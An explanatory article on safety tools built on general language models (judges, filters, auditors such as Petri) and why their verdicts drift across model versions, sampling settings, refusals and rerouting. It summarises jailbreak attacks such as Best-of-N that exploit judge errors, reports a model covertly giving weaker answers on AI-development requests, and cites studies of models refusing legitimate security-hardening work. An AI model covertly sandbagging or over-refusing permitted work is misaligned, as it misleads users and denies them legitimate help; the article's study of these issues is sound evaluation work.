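# AI safety tools that depend on one general language model: version drift and reproducibility

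## How a safety tool is built on a general language model

A general language model is a program that takes in text and returns text, and its maker has trained it for many uses. Claude, GPT and Gemini are examples. Most people use them as chatbots, but other software can also send requests over the internet to the company that runs the model (the provider) and get answers back. Many AI safety tools work this way. They grade safety tests, block harmful messages, probe other AI models for bad behavior and check the customers of companies that sell dangerous materials. The tool's developer writes some instructions and code, while the provider trains, updates and eventually retires the model.

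Using a general language model makes safety tools cheap to build, but a tool's results can change when the model does, even if the tool's instructions and code stay the same. This is called version drift. It can leave a developer unable to reproduce last year's verdicts or to tell whether this year's are better. The easiest way to see where drift can enter is to look at the parts of a single tool.

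### The parts of a tool

Anthropic's developer guide *Content moderation* contains the full code of a small filter for website comments. The code includes a list of twelve unsafe categories, among them hate, self-harm and violent crimes. For each comment, it puts the comment and the list into a prompt, the text sent to the model. The prompt includes instructions to decide whether the comment warrants moderation and to answer in JSON, a strict format that other programs can read, with a field named "violation" set to true or false. The code sends the prompt to a specific model, claude-haiku-4-5-20251001. A few lines of code, called the parser, then read the "violation" field to determine whether the comment passes.

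In a second version, the model returns a risk level from 0 to 3, and the developer chooses what happens at each level. Anthropic suggests blocking high-risk messages automatically and having a person review users who send many medium-risk ones. In Anthropic's example, the model rates a threat against someone's family as high risk and a warning that 5G phones are controlling people as medium risk.

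Small edits to any part can change the outcome. The comment "It is a great time to invest in gold!" passes when the prompt lists only category names, but becomes a violation when the developer adds definitions, because the definition of "Specialized Advice" covers financial advice. The parser accepts only clean JSON, and models sometimes wrap JSON in formatting marks. The November 2026 text of the guide has an extra line in the prompt that forbids those marks; the June 2026 text of Anthropic's *Content moderation* does not. An answer that the parser can't read stops the sample program with an error, so anyone who uses the program in production has to decide whether to block the comment, let it through or send it to a person.

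A simpler, invented example is the reply grader, which a company uses to find chatbot replies that would help someone do harm. Its developer writes a prompt asking a general language model to score each reply from 1 (harmless) to 10 (serious help with serious harm). The code flags every reply that scores 7 or more, and a person reads the flagged ones. A harmless reply that gets flagged is a false positive, and it takes a minute of the reviewer's time. A harmful reply that scores 6 is a false negative, and nobody reviews it. Lowering the threshold to 6 would catch more harmful replies but also flag more harmless ones. A change in score affects the verdict only if it crosses the threshold, so with a threshold of 7, a move from 2 to 5 has no effect, while a move from 6 to 7 gets the reply flagged.

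### Four kinds of tool

The reply grader is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or classify text. Judges do most of the marking in AI safety testing because the tests produce far more answers than people could read. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, call them the primary way to evaluate safety at scale and report that general models are the usual choice. They write a judge's verdict as *f*(*x* | *s*), where *x* is the text to judge, *s* is the safety policy in the prompt, and the result is SAFE or UNSAFE. The judge has to work out what the text is about and how severe it is, then apply the policy. For example, the sentence "women have historically been discriminated against" relates to the category of violence and hate, but it is neutral information of low severity, so it counts as safe under their policy.

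Filters do similar work on live traffic, where a verdict blocks a message immediately. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes a ready-made filter that looks for attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Its short configuration sets the model to gpt-4.1-mini, the confidence threshold to 0.7, and the maximum number of conversation turns to read to ten. OpenAI tested the filter with four different base models on a sample of 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. ROC AUC, the chance that the filter gives a random attack a higher confidence score than a random harmless conversation, was 0.999 with gpt-4.1, 0.994 with gpt-5, 0.928 with gpt-4.1-mini and 0.813 with gpt-5-mini. With at most 1% of harmless conversations flagged, the filter caught every attack when it ran on gpt-4.1 and none when it ran on gpt-4.1-mini, the default. The gpt-4.1 result may be slightly inflated, since that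 model also wrote the harmless conversations in the sample. Even so, the choice of model clearly had a large effect on how good the filter was.

Automated auditors test other models for problematic behavior. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the best-known one, Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and later handed to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. A Petri run uses three models. An auditor model follows a paragraph of instructions to invent a user and a situation, then talks to the target model, the one under test, for up to 30 turns. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy or signs that the target recognized it was being tested. An optional filter holds back auditor messages that score below 0.6 for realism. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the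 UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. The command that starts an audit specifies each of the three models separately, and changing the auditor or the judge can change the scores of a target that has stayed the same.

Screening assistants collect evidence about a person or organization so that a human can make a decision. In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) tested one for companies that sell synthetic DNA. A model with web search returned "flag", "no flag" or "undetermined" for each check of a customer, and a person made the final decision on the order.

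### Why developers choose a general model

The older way to build a filter is to train a specialized classifier, a smaller model that learns one task from thousands of examples labeled by people. With a general model, a written instruction replaces those examples, so a developer can have a first version of the reply grader running in an afternoon.

Anthropic's *Moderasi konten*, the Indonesian edition of the same guide, gives further reasons to use a general model. When the moderation policy changes, the developer edits the prompt, whereas a classifier would need new labels and more training. One model covers many languages and can handle images. It can also explain each decision, which helps when a user or regulator asks for a reason. The labor savings are hard to dispute, though Anthropic sells the model, and a specialized classifier can still be the better choice for a narrow task that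 never changes.

The tool also gets upgrades without any work by its developer. In June 2026 Anthropic estimated the cost of filtering one billion short posts a month at $36,100 with Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model it recommended for the job. By November it recommended Claude Haiku 5.5, and the estimate had dropped to $3,610. Quality usually rises from one release to the next as well, but not always. In OpenAI's figures for the jailbreak check, gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini each did worse than their gpt-4.1 counterparts.

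### Inside the request

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model responds to any input. A model whose weights have changed is a different model, even if its name stays the same. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's cost estimate uses about 3.5 characters per token. To write an answer, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token, and the process repeats. Picking the token is called sampling.

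Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters into it. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low *T* widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. Suppose the reply grader is scoring a borderline reply, and at temperature 1 the token "7" has a probability of 55% and "6" has 45%. Over a hundred runs, it will flag the reply about 55 times. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 60% and 40%. The formula is undefined at 0, so by convention temperature 0 means always taking the most likely token, and the grader should then write "7" every time. This is why developers of judges and filters often set it to 0. The repeated score makes a close call look settled, even though the model still gives "7" only a slightly higher probability than "6".

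A model name can identify a snapshot, which the provider promises not to change but can retire, or it can be an alias, which the provider can point at a newer version. The two can look almost identical. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6, from the next generation, is itself a snapshot. Aliases ending in "-latest" are easier to spot. Anthropic has offered them for convenience during testing and has advised developers to use exact versions in finished products.

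### What the developer controls

Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, treats a model's output as a function of everything that goes into producing it: Schmalbach, in *How Model Updates Break LLM Reproducibility*, lists the model version, weights, system behavior, sampling settings, tools, serving equipment and the request itself. A safety tool adds a parser and a threshold at the end. For an item *x*, the verdict *v* is then

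$$v = F(w, g, s, h, r, p, c;\ x)$$

| Symbol | What it stands for | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | The model's weights | Provider; the developer only picks a name |
| *g* | The provider's own instructions and safety filters | Provider |
| *s* | Sampling settings, such as temperature | Shared; some models allow no choice |
| *h* | The hardware and software that run the model | Provider |
| *r* | Search tools and what they find | Developer picks the tools; the contents change by themselves |
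| *p* | The prompt | Developer |
| *c* | The parser, threshold and rules | Developer |

Naming a snapshot fixes *w* but not *g* or *h*. Anthropic says that the weights behind a model's name stay fixed, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, which occasionally produces small differences in behavior. The filters in *g* can also step in before the model answers. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, safety classifiers may decline a request to Claude Fable 5.1. The developer's code then receives the word "refusal" or, if the developer has set this up, an answer from another model. This is a real possibility for the reply grader, because its job is to read harmful text.

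Developers are also losing control over sampling settings. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the page for customers who use the model through Amazon's cloud service, requires temperature to be set to 1.0 or left unset. A developer who moved the reply grader to that model could no longer set the temperature to 0. Anthropic's filter code included the line "temperature=0" in June 2026, with a comment saying it was for increased consistency, but the line was gone by November.

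A developer can control *w*, *g*, *s* and *h* by downloading a model with open weights and running it on their own machines, but this costs money and rules out the strongest models. Other developers control the prompt and the code, can influence two other items, and depend on the provider for the rest.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

"Reproducible" can mean that a tool returns the same text, that it reaches the same verdict, or that a study using it comes to the same conclusion. If the parser and threshold are unchanged, the same text guarantees the same verdict, and the same verdicts on every item guarantee the same conclusion. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, the reply grader can produce a differently worded explanation each time and still output "8".

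A few changed verdicts can reverse a comparison between two chatbots or leave it the same, depending on which replies they affect. Suppose the grader scores 200 replies from each chatbot and flags 30 from the first and 34 from the second, so the first looks safer. In a second run, three of the first chatbot's replies rise from 6 to 7 and are now flagged, while three of the second's fall from 7 to 6 and no longer are. The count is now 33 to 31 and the ranking has reversed, although only 6 of 400 verdicts changed. If all six changes had been in one chatbot's replies, three up and three down, the totals would not have shown them. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) rerun safety judges at temperature 0 and measure both effects. Their "vote change" is the percentage of single judgments that differ between runs, and their "winrate change" is how far one model's overall win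 rate against another shifts. They also note that researchers tend to run a judge once and assume it would give the same answers again.

How consistent a tool's results need to be depends on its use. A safety benchmark can tolerate a few changed verdicts if the ranking of the models stays the same. A filter or a screening assistant needs consistent individual verdicts, because each one affects a particular person even when the average is unchanged. Petri's auditor makes up a new conversation on each run, so its users have to check whether the scores agree across many conversations rather than expect identical text.

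## Errors, biases and refusals that come from the base model

A tool that returns the same verdict every time can still be wrong. The reply grader's judgment comes from its base model's training and the developer's prompt. If the model tends to mistake instructions for harmless fiction when they are written as a story, the grader will tend to underrate the harm in replies that read like stories, however carefully the developer has written the code around the model.

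Developers often run a judge several times and take the majority verdict, but that doesn't fix this kind of error. Let *q* be the chance that a single run flags a particular harmful reply. If nine runs vote, the chance that at least five of them flag it is

$$P = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{9-k}$$

When *q* is 0.8, the vote catches the reply 98% of the time, better than one run. When the reply is one of the stories and *q* is only 0.2, the vote catches it 2% of the time, much worse than one run. Voting makes the model's usual answer more likely, whether that answer is right or wrong. Often it changes little because the runs already agree. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran their 11 safety judges, most gave almost exactly the same verdicts.

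### How often safety judges are wrong

The worst error figures come from replies to deliberate attacks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) put 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests, to four open-weight chatbots. They used five methods, from asking plainly to searching automatically for wording that gets past a chatbot's safety training. An automatic judge flagged the replies it rated harmful. People then scored 6,642 of the flagged replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. They rated 5,205 of them harmless, so nearly four out of five flags in the sample were false positives.

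Schwinn and colleagues then gave 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful, to four other judges. The judges averaged about 55%, while guessing would score 50%. Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. On replies from one chatbot, the ROC AUC of a judge called JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, while guessing would give 0.5.

This result describes judges on hard cases and doesn't show that safety judges are useless. The sample contains only replies that one judge had already flagged, so it leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. The four judges were also specialized classifiers rather than general models. But researchers who test attacks collect these hard cases. One attack, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly garbled versions of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful, so it finds the judge's mistakes as well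 as the chatbot's. In one of the comparisons, on a small Gemma model, Best-of-N looked like the strongest attack. After Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each success rate by the share of flags that people had confirmed, it ranked weakest.

Judges also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 human-labeled replies, half harmful and half harmless, as bullet lists, news items or stories. Human labels for the rewritten replies matched the original labels almost perfectly, so the rewriting had preserved the harm. A judge built for HarmBench missed 6 of the 50 harmful replies (12%) in their original form and 18 (36%) when they were rewritten as stories. This is the 0.24 increase in the false negative rate that the paper is known for.

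Of the other three judges, ShieldGemma went from missing 50% of harmful stories to missing 70%, and WildGuard went from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 caught as many harmful stories as before but flagged more harmless ones. The bullet lists made almost no difference to any of the three. All four judges ran at temperature 0, so averaging over repeated runs would not have removed the misses.

General models can have biases that distort their safety judgments. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired each of their chatbot replies with a copy that opened with an apology for being unable to answer, then asked language models which was safer. The rest of the text was identical, so the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo picked the copy with the apology almost every time, and GPT-4o's net preference for it was 83%. Cohere's Command R had a 49% net preference for the original, while the larger Command R Plus was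 barely affected. Real refusals tend to start with an apology, and a model that learns this link can end up rewarding the apology itself.

The effect shrinks when the two replies come from different chatbots, as they do in a real comparison. Adding the apology to one chatbot's replies moved its win rate by at most 15 points. The order in which the judge saw the two replies had a larger effect, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. A developer can cancel the order effect by asking twice with the replies swapped. The apology effect is harder to remove because some chatbots do apologize more than others. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges that agreed more often with human labels were not reliably harder to fool, so a good score on a labeled test set doesn't show that a judge is hard to fool.

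Some errors concern content. After a joint testing exercise in several languages, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) listed their judge's mistakes in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. It accepted replies that encouraged malicious acts as long as they gave no detailed steps. It treated information as private even when the authorities had deliberately published it, and it missed what a request meant in its own region.

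### What a prompt can and can't change

The obvious fix is a prompt that spells out the policy and warns the judge about stories and apologies. Alloula and colleagues tested how much the policy in the prompt matters, using 13 judges, ten of them general models. When they first removed the policy, accuracy stayed within 0.02, so the judges were already applying something close to it.

The judge models were then given altered policies. One version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted even neutral information on a sensitive subject as unsafe. To follow these policies, the judges would have had to change more than 15% of their verdicts on a multilingual set of requests, but on average they changed about 5%. A company could therefore write a prompt telling its filter to let a self-harm support group talk freely and still get mostly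 the policy that the model's maker trained into the model.

When Alloula and colleagues told the judge models that only ball sports were unsafe, most of them followed this odd definition and sorted every item correctly. But when the items were dangerous in the ordinary sense and had nothing to do with sport, the Claude models and a small Cohere model got between 15% and 45% of them wrong. When the researchers kept the definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with classes 1 and 2, the judges changed over twice as many verdicts as before. The models therefore seem to keep their own sense of "unsafe" even when the prompt defines it differently. Developers can easily try neutral labels, though even with them the judges fell short of the stated policy.

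A prompt works better when the model lacks a fact. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, which were unlikely to appear in the judges' training data. Adding a one-line explanation of the new term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06 (F1 combines misses and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1).

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) seems to show that the judge's prompt matters a lot. Zhang wrote 12 versions of one judging prompt, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each version to judge six chatbots' answers to all 400 HarmBench requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. Most of that variation came from surface wording. Prompts that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist"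 produced higher rates than prompts that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator".

The breakdown by subject helps reconcile the two studies. Across the 12 prompts, the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points for copyright and by at most 5.4 points for any other subject. People also disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a song is harmful. Wording had a large effect where the model's own boundary was probably loose, but little effect on chemical weapons or harassment. It also changed verdicts in ways nobody had asked for. Zhang had no human labels, so it isn't clear which prompt was closest to right.

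When a developer picks a base model, then, they also pick a policy, and the policies differ. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six general models about 350 requests with a chatbot's answers, in English and five other languages. Most of the requests asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The rest concerned violence and similar harms. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

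$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement among the judges and *D*ₑ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

The judges agreed 74% of the time on whether an English answer in the advice group was safe, but alpha was −0.04. Most judges called nearly everything safe, so their verdicts would often match by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. For violence, alpha was 0.60 in English and 0.42 in Telugu, but that group was easier to judge because most of its answers were refusals or standard disclaimers. A single judge's verdict could also change with the language. Gemini 2.5 Flash called a Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked a warning, but passed the English original, which lacked the same warning.

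Again there were no human labels, so the study can't show whether Haiku or the other models were right. A bank might agree with Haiku, but it would be odd for the bank's safety policy to depend on which model its developer happened to choose.

### Refusals and rerouting

Sometimes a safety tool returns no verdict because its base model refuses the input. These tools routinely process text that looks dangerous, and general models learn in training to avoid such text. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested models on 2,390 real examples from a US college competition in defending computer networks. The models refused requests that contained security keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system against attack. They also refused more often when users stated that they had permission for the task. A developer who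 adds "you are an authorized safety grader" to a prompt should probably check that the line doesn't increase refusals.

Language models used as judges can also refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian language model whose developers used Claude to grade its answers on a Portuguese version of a common chatbot test. The paper reports that Claude declined to score two of the six safety items, whichever model had written the answer and whatever the answer contained. The safety average was therefore based on four items, which the original report did not disclose.

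Refusals and other safeguards cause problems at other stages of research too. GPT-4o-mini refused to reword several violent requests in the Vishnubhotla study, so the researchers wrote those variations by hand. Acelas and colleagues dropped models from their study of DNA customers because the models refused the work. *AfriGuard* (2026), on safety in African languages, reports that the cautious design of many models makes them less suitable for judging answers, especially in languages with little training data. Schwinn and colleagues left commercial models out of their study partly because sending them harmful text to grade often got the account suspended.

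A provider's filters can reroute requests to a different model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers the flagged requests instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also said most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being, and the filters would sometimes flag harmless requests. The average over all sessions is therefore a poor guide to how often a tool that works mainly on biology will be rerouted.

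Fable 5 briefly had a worse kind of filter, one that left no trace. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had the model give deliberately weaker answers to requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected roughly 0.03% of traffic. Two days after the launch, Anthropic told WIRED that it had made the wrong tradeoff and would make the safeguard visible, according to *11th June 2026* by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The share was tiny, but tools that test and audit AI models do work closely related to AI development, and their developers would have had no way to count the affected answers.

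### What a refusal becomes in the data

A developer who expects refusals to show up as errors will miss them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal arrives as a normal response with the word "refusal" in a field called "stop_reason". The models that behave this way include Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for content moderation. A classifier can also cut an answer off partway. According to Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, the code then gets the partial text and no message that explains it. If the reply grader's parser looks for a score and finds half a sentence, the result depends on how its code handles a missing score, which the developer may not have thought much about.

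Suppose the grader reads 1,000 replies, of which 100 (10%) are harmful. It refuses to score 30 of the harmful replies and 10 of the harmless ones, and scores the rest correctly.

| What the code does with a refusal | What ends up in the data | Harmful rate it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the reply | A missing value | 70 of 960, or 7.3% |
| Treats "no flag found" as a pass | 30 false "safe" verdicts | 70 of 1,000, or 7.0% |
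| Treats it as a flag | 10 false flags | 110 of 1,000, or 11.0% |
| Sends the reply to another model | A second model's verdict | Depends on that model |

Skipping looks like the neutral choice, but it pushes the rate down, because refusals cluster on the harmful replies. If *h* is the true harmful rate and the judge refuses a share *r*ₕ of the harmful replies and *r*ₛ of the harmless ones, the rate it reports after skipping is

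$$\hat{h} = \frac{h(1-r_h)}{h(1-r_h) + (1-h)(1-r_s)}$$

This equals *h* only when the two refusal shares are the same (or when *h* is 0 or 1). A chatbot can also look safer than another because its replies are alarming enough that the judge refuses to rate them.

In a live filter, how refusals are handled determines which messages reach people. If the filter passes messages that the model refuses to judge, it fails on the messages most likely to be dangerous, and an attacker could exploit this by adding alarming text to trigger a refusal. Blocking them is safer but also stops legitimate messages, such as a nurse's question about an overdose. If refusals are rare, sending them all to a person for review is probably the best option.

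Passing a refused item to a second model supplies the missing verdict, but the scores then mix two models' standards of harm. The models can also differ greatly in quality, as the base models in OpenAI's jailbreak tests did, so the data should show which model gave each verdict, which isn't hard to arrange. Anthropic adds a category to the response that separates a classifier's block from the model's own refusal. Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), marks a declined request as "content_filter" and can try up to three other models in turn. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* recommends reporting how often the judge refused each sensitive item, next to the average score.

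### Access for vetted users

Anthropic now runs two programs to allow some of the legitimate work that its filters block. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply to the Cyber Verification Program for advanced cyber abilities on Claude Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and some other models. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists similar access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models whose safeguards allow more biology. Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

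By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring, which could matter to a tool that handles customers' personal details. Some security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic stores nothing can keep that agreement for now. The programs serve two professions, and a developer whose grader reads extremist posts or suicide notes belongs to neither.

Vetted access also makes a tool harder to reproduce. A biosecurity group in the program can publish its prompt, its code and the exact model name, but a group without access may get refusals instead of verdicts when it reruns everything.

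### Do better models make better tools?

Some of these errors may become less common as base models improve. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) used a judge to identify refusals. The first version, on GPT-4.1-mini, also counted as refusals replies in which the chatbot declined but then gave general information about the harmful topic. A later version, on GPT-5-mini with a new prompt, agreed closely with the researchers' own reading. The model and the prompt changed together, so the improvement may not be due to the model alone, but a stronger model would be expected to avoid this kind of mistake. The same is true of errors caused by unfamiliar slang. In the test with new slang and events, the smaller models matched GPT-5.2 only when they were given the explanations.

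The case is weaker for the other errors. Among the judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested, the apology swayed Llama 3 70B more than Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o more than GPT-4o-mini, although the smaller Claude 3 model did worse than the larger one. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may resist better. Alloula and colleagues tested more recent judges and found that the accurate ones were no more likely to follow a changed policy. Safety training could explain this, since a provider that improves it may well make the model's own boundary harder to change. OpenAI's jailbreak check also got worse when it moved from gpt-4.1 to gpt-5.

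Refusals can get worse because a model is more capable. Anthropic gave Fable 5's abilities as the reason for its broad filters. In its own tests, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers sent those tasks to Opus 4.8. A grader that reads exploit code would therefore have gained almost nothing from the upgrade.

Providers can loosen the filters again. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. The change helps a tool that reads medical questions but does little for one that looks for dangerous biology. Either tool's behavior could change that month while its prompt, code and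 base model name stayed the same.

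## Why one model version gives different answers to the same input

A developer who specifies a model snapshot and keeps the prompt fixed can still get a score of 7 on Monday and 6 on Tuesday for the same reply. The weights haven't changed, so the difference comes from how the provider's machines use them to compute an answer. The software picks tokens partly by chance, and the machines make rounding errors that vary with server load and hardware. Temperature controls only how tokens are picked, so lowering it doesn't remove the rounding errors.

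### Random sampling

At any temperature above 0, a borderline verdict depends on chance, as with the reply grader's 55–45 split between "7" and "6". Developers can end up with this behavior without choosing it. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. aisev sets no temperature when it calls its judge, so the provider silently applies its default of 1.0. Items near the decision boundary flipped between pass and fail across identical runs, and disagreement on a single item reached about 50% over 20 runs.

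One remedy is to set a seed, a number that starts the random-number generator, so that it produces the same series of draws each time. But as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed fixes only the sampling. If the probabilities come out slightly different, the same draws can pick different tokens. Temperature 0 has the same limit, because slight differences in the probabilities can also change which token is most likely.

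### Sums that depend on their order

Computers usually store the numbers inside a model in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits. A computer that kept only three digits would record 1230 + 23.4 as 1250. The order in which a computer adds numbers therefore affects which digits are lost. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ returns 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 returns 0.1. The post also reports that adding eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

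A model's score for each possible next token comes from many such sums. The operations that generate text add in a fixed order, even though a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models, does thousands of calculations at once. When Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was the same to the last bit every time. The company showed that the common explanation for varying answers, that a GPU adds up results in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong for language models.

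### Other people's requests

Batching changes the order in which a chip adds numbers. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes many users' requests together, and its software divides each sum according to the size of the batch. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a single sum among several cores and then combine the partial totals. The two methods add the same numbers in a different order, so their results can differ in the last digits.

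Given exactly the same set of requests, the server would return exactly the same answers. But a developer can't see or control how many other people are using the server, so to the developer the answers vary unpredictably, even though no text leaks from one user's request into another's. Answers can also vary when the server processes a long prompt in pieces on one occasion and all at once on another.

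At temperature 0, a rounding difference can change the output only if two tokens are almost tied for most likely. The reply grader's split is wide compared with a rounding error, so at temperature 0 its score should almost never change. The score is more likely to vary with a judge that writes an explanation first, because the judge may produce hundreds of tokens before the score, and a near tie at any of them can lead to a different explanation and sometimes a different score.

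Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. At that point, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The same calculation can also give a different result on another GPU model or with another version of the software library, even if repeated runs on each setup always match. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 through its own service and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so a developer who moves a tool between them shouldn't assume that the last digits of the calculated numbers will match.

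### The fix and its cost

Thinking Machines changed the software to divide each sum the same way regardless of batch size. For attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, the software normally splits a sum over 1,000 tokens into equal pieces, one for each core it has to fill. The new version always uses pieces of 256 tokens, which gives three full pieces and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

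Deterministic generation was slower. On one GPU with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after Thinking Machines improved the attention code. The improved version still took 62% longer than the standard software, although the company had not tried hard to optimize it. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a post by a company that sells AI code editing, puts the overhead at about 34%, which is plausible but comes from a vendor.

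Researchers have since tried methods that take less compute. *LLM-42* (2026) uses verified speculation, which generates tokens the fast way and then checks them. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) looks at training the model itself so that its top choice leads by a wider margin and rounding errors change fewer tokens. All of these fixes require control of the server or the weights, so only developers who run an open-weight model themselves can apply them.

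### What temperature 0 fixes

Setting the temperature to 0 removes much of the variation. Tamba made 690 calls under seven conditions, covering two providers and three tiers of model. A temperature of 0 made answers flip less often, but one or two of seven borderline items stayed unstable, even with top_k, a setting that limits the choice to the *k* likeliest tokens, at 1. Since all seven items were borderline, the share of unstable items in an ordinary test set would be much smaller.

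*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two small OpenAI models as judges at temperatures 1 and 0. Lowering the temperature cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate, a measure of how often repeated verdicts differ, from 13.3% to 2.8%. GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate fell less, from 13.9% to 7.9%. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of 29 questions, and its flip rate on one of them was 50%.

How much lowering the temperature helps depends on the model and the task. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that between 38% and 100% of a judge's run-to-run variance came from sampling at temperature 0.7, and one judge became fully deterministic at 0. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which had models assess the quality of software requirements, found substantial variation at both 0 and 0.3 and no consistent gain from lowering the temperature.

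Scores can vary from run to run without making a ranking less accurate. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) scored 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a reply's five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, but the correlation between the average scores and the true ranking stayed at about 0.88 at all three temperatures. A stable ranking may be good enough for a benchmark, but not for a live filter.

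### Providers are withdrawing the control

Google deprecated temperature, top_k and top_p (which limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together reach probability *p*) in its Gemini API on July 21, 2026. According to Google's guide, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the three settings, and later generations will return an error. Google advises developers who want more determinism to write explicit rules in the system instruction. Clear rules may well reduce borderline cases, but they don't turn off random sampling. Ignoring the setting is riskier than rejecting it, because a judge whose code still contains "temperature=0" will keep running with no sign that the setting has no effect.

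OpenAI had already restricted the temperature setting. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on its developer forum, quotes an error message rejecting a temperature of 0.2 and allowing only the default of 1. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither a custom temperature nor a custom top_p. It also doesn't return log probabilities, which show how likely each candidate token was. Without them, a developer can't tell from a single call that "7" was only slightly more likely than "6", and has to repeat the call to find out.

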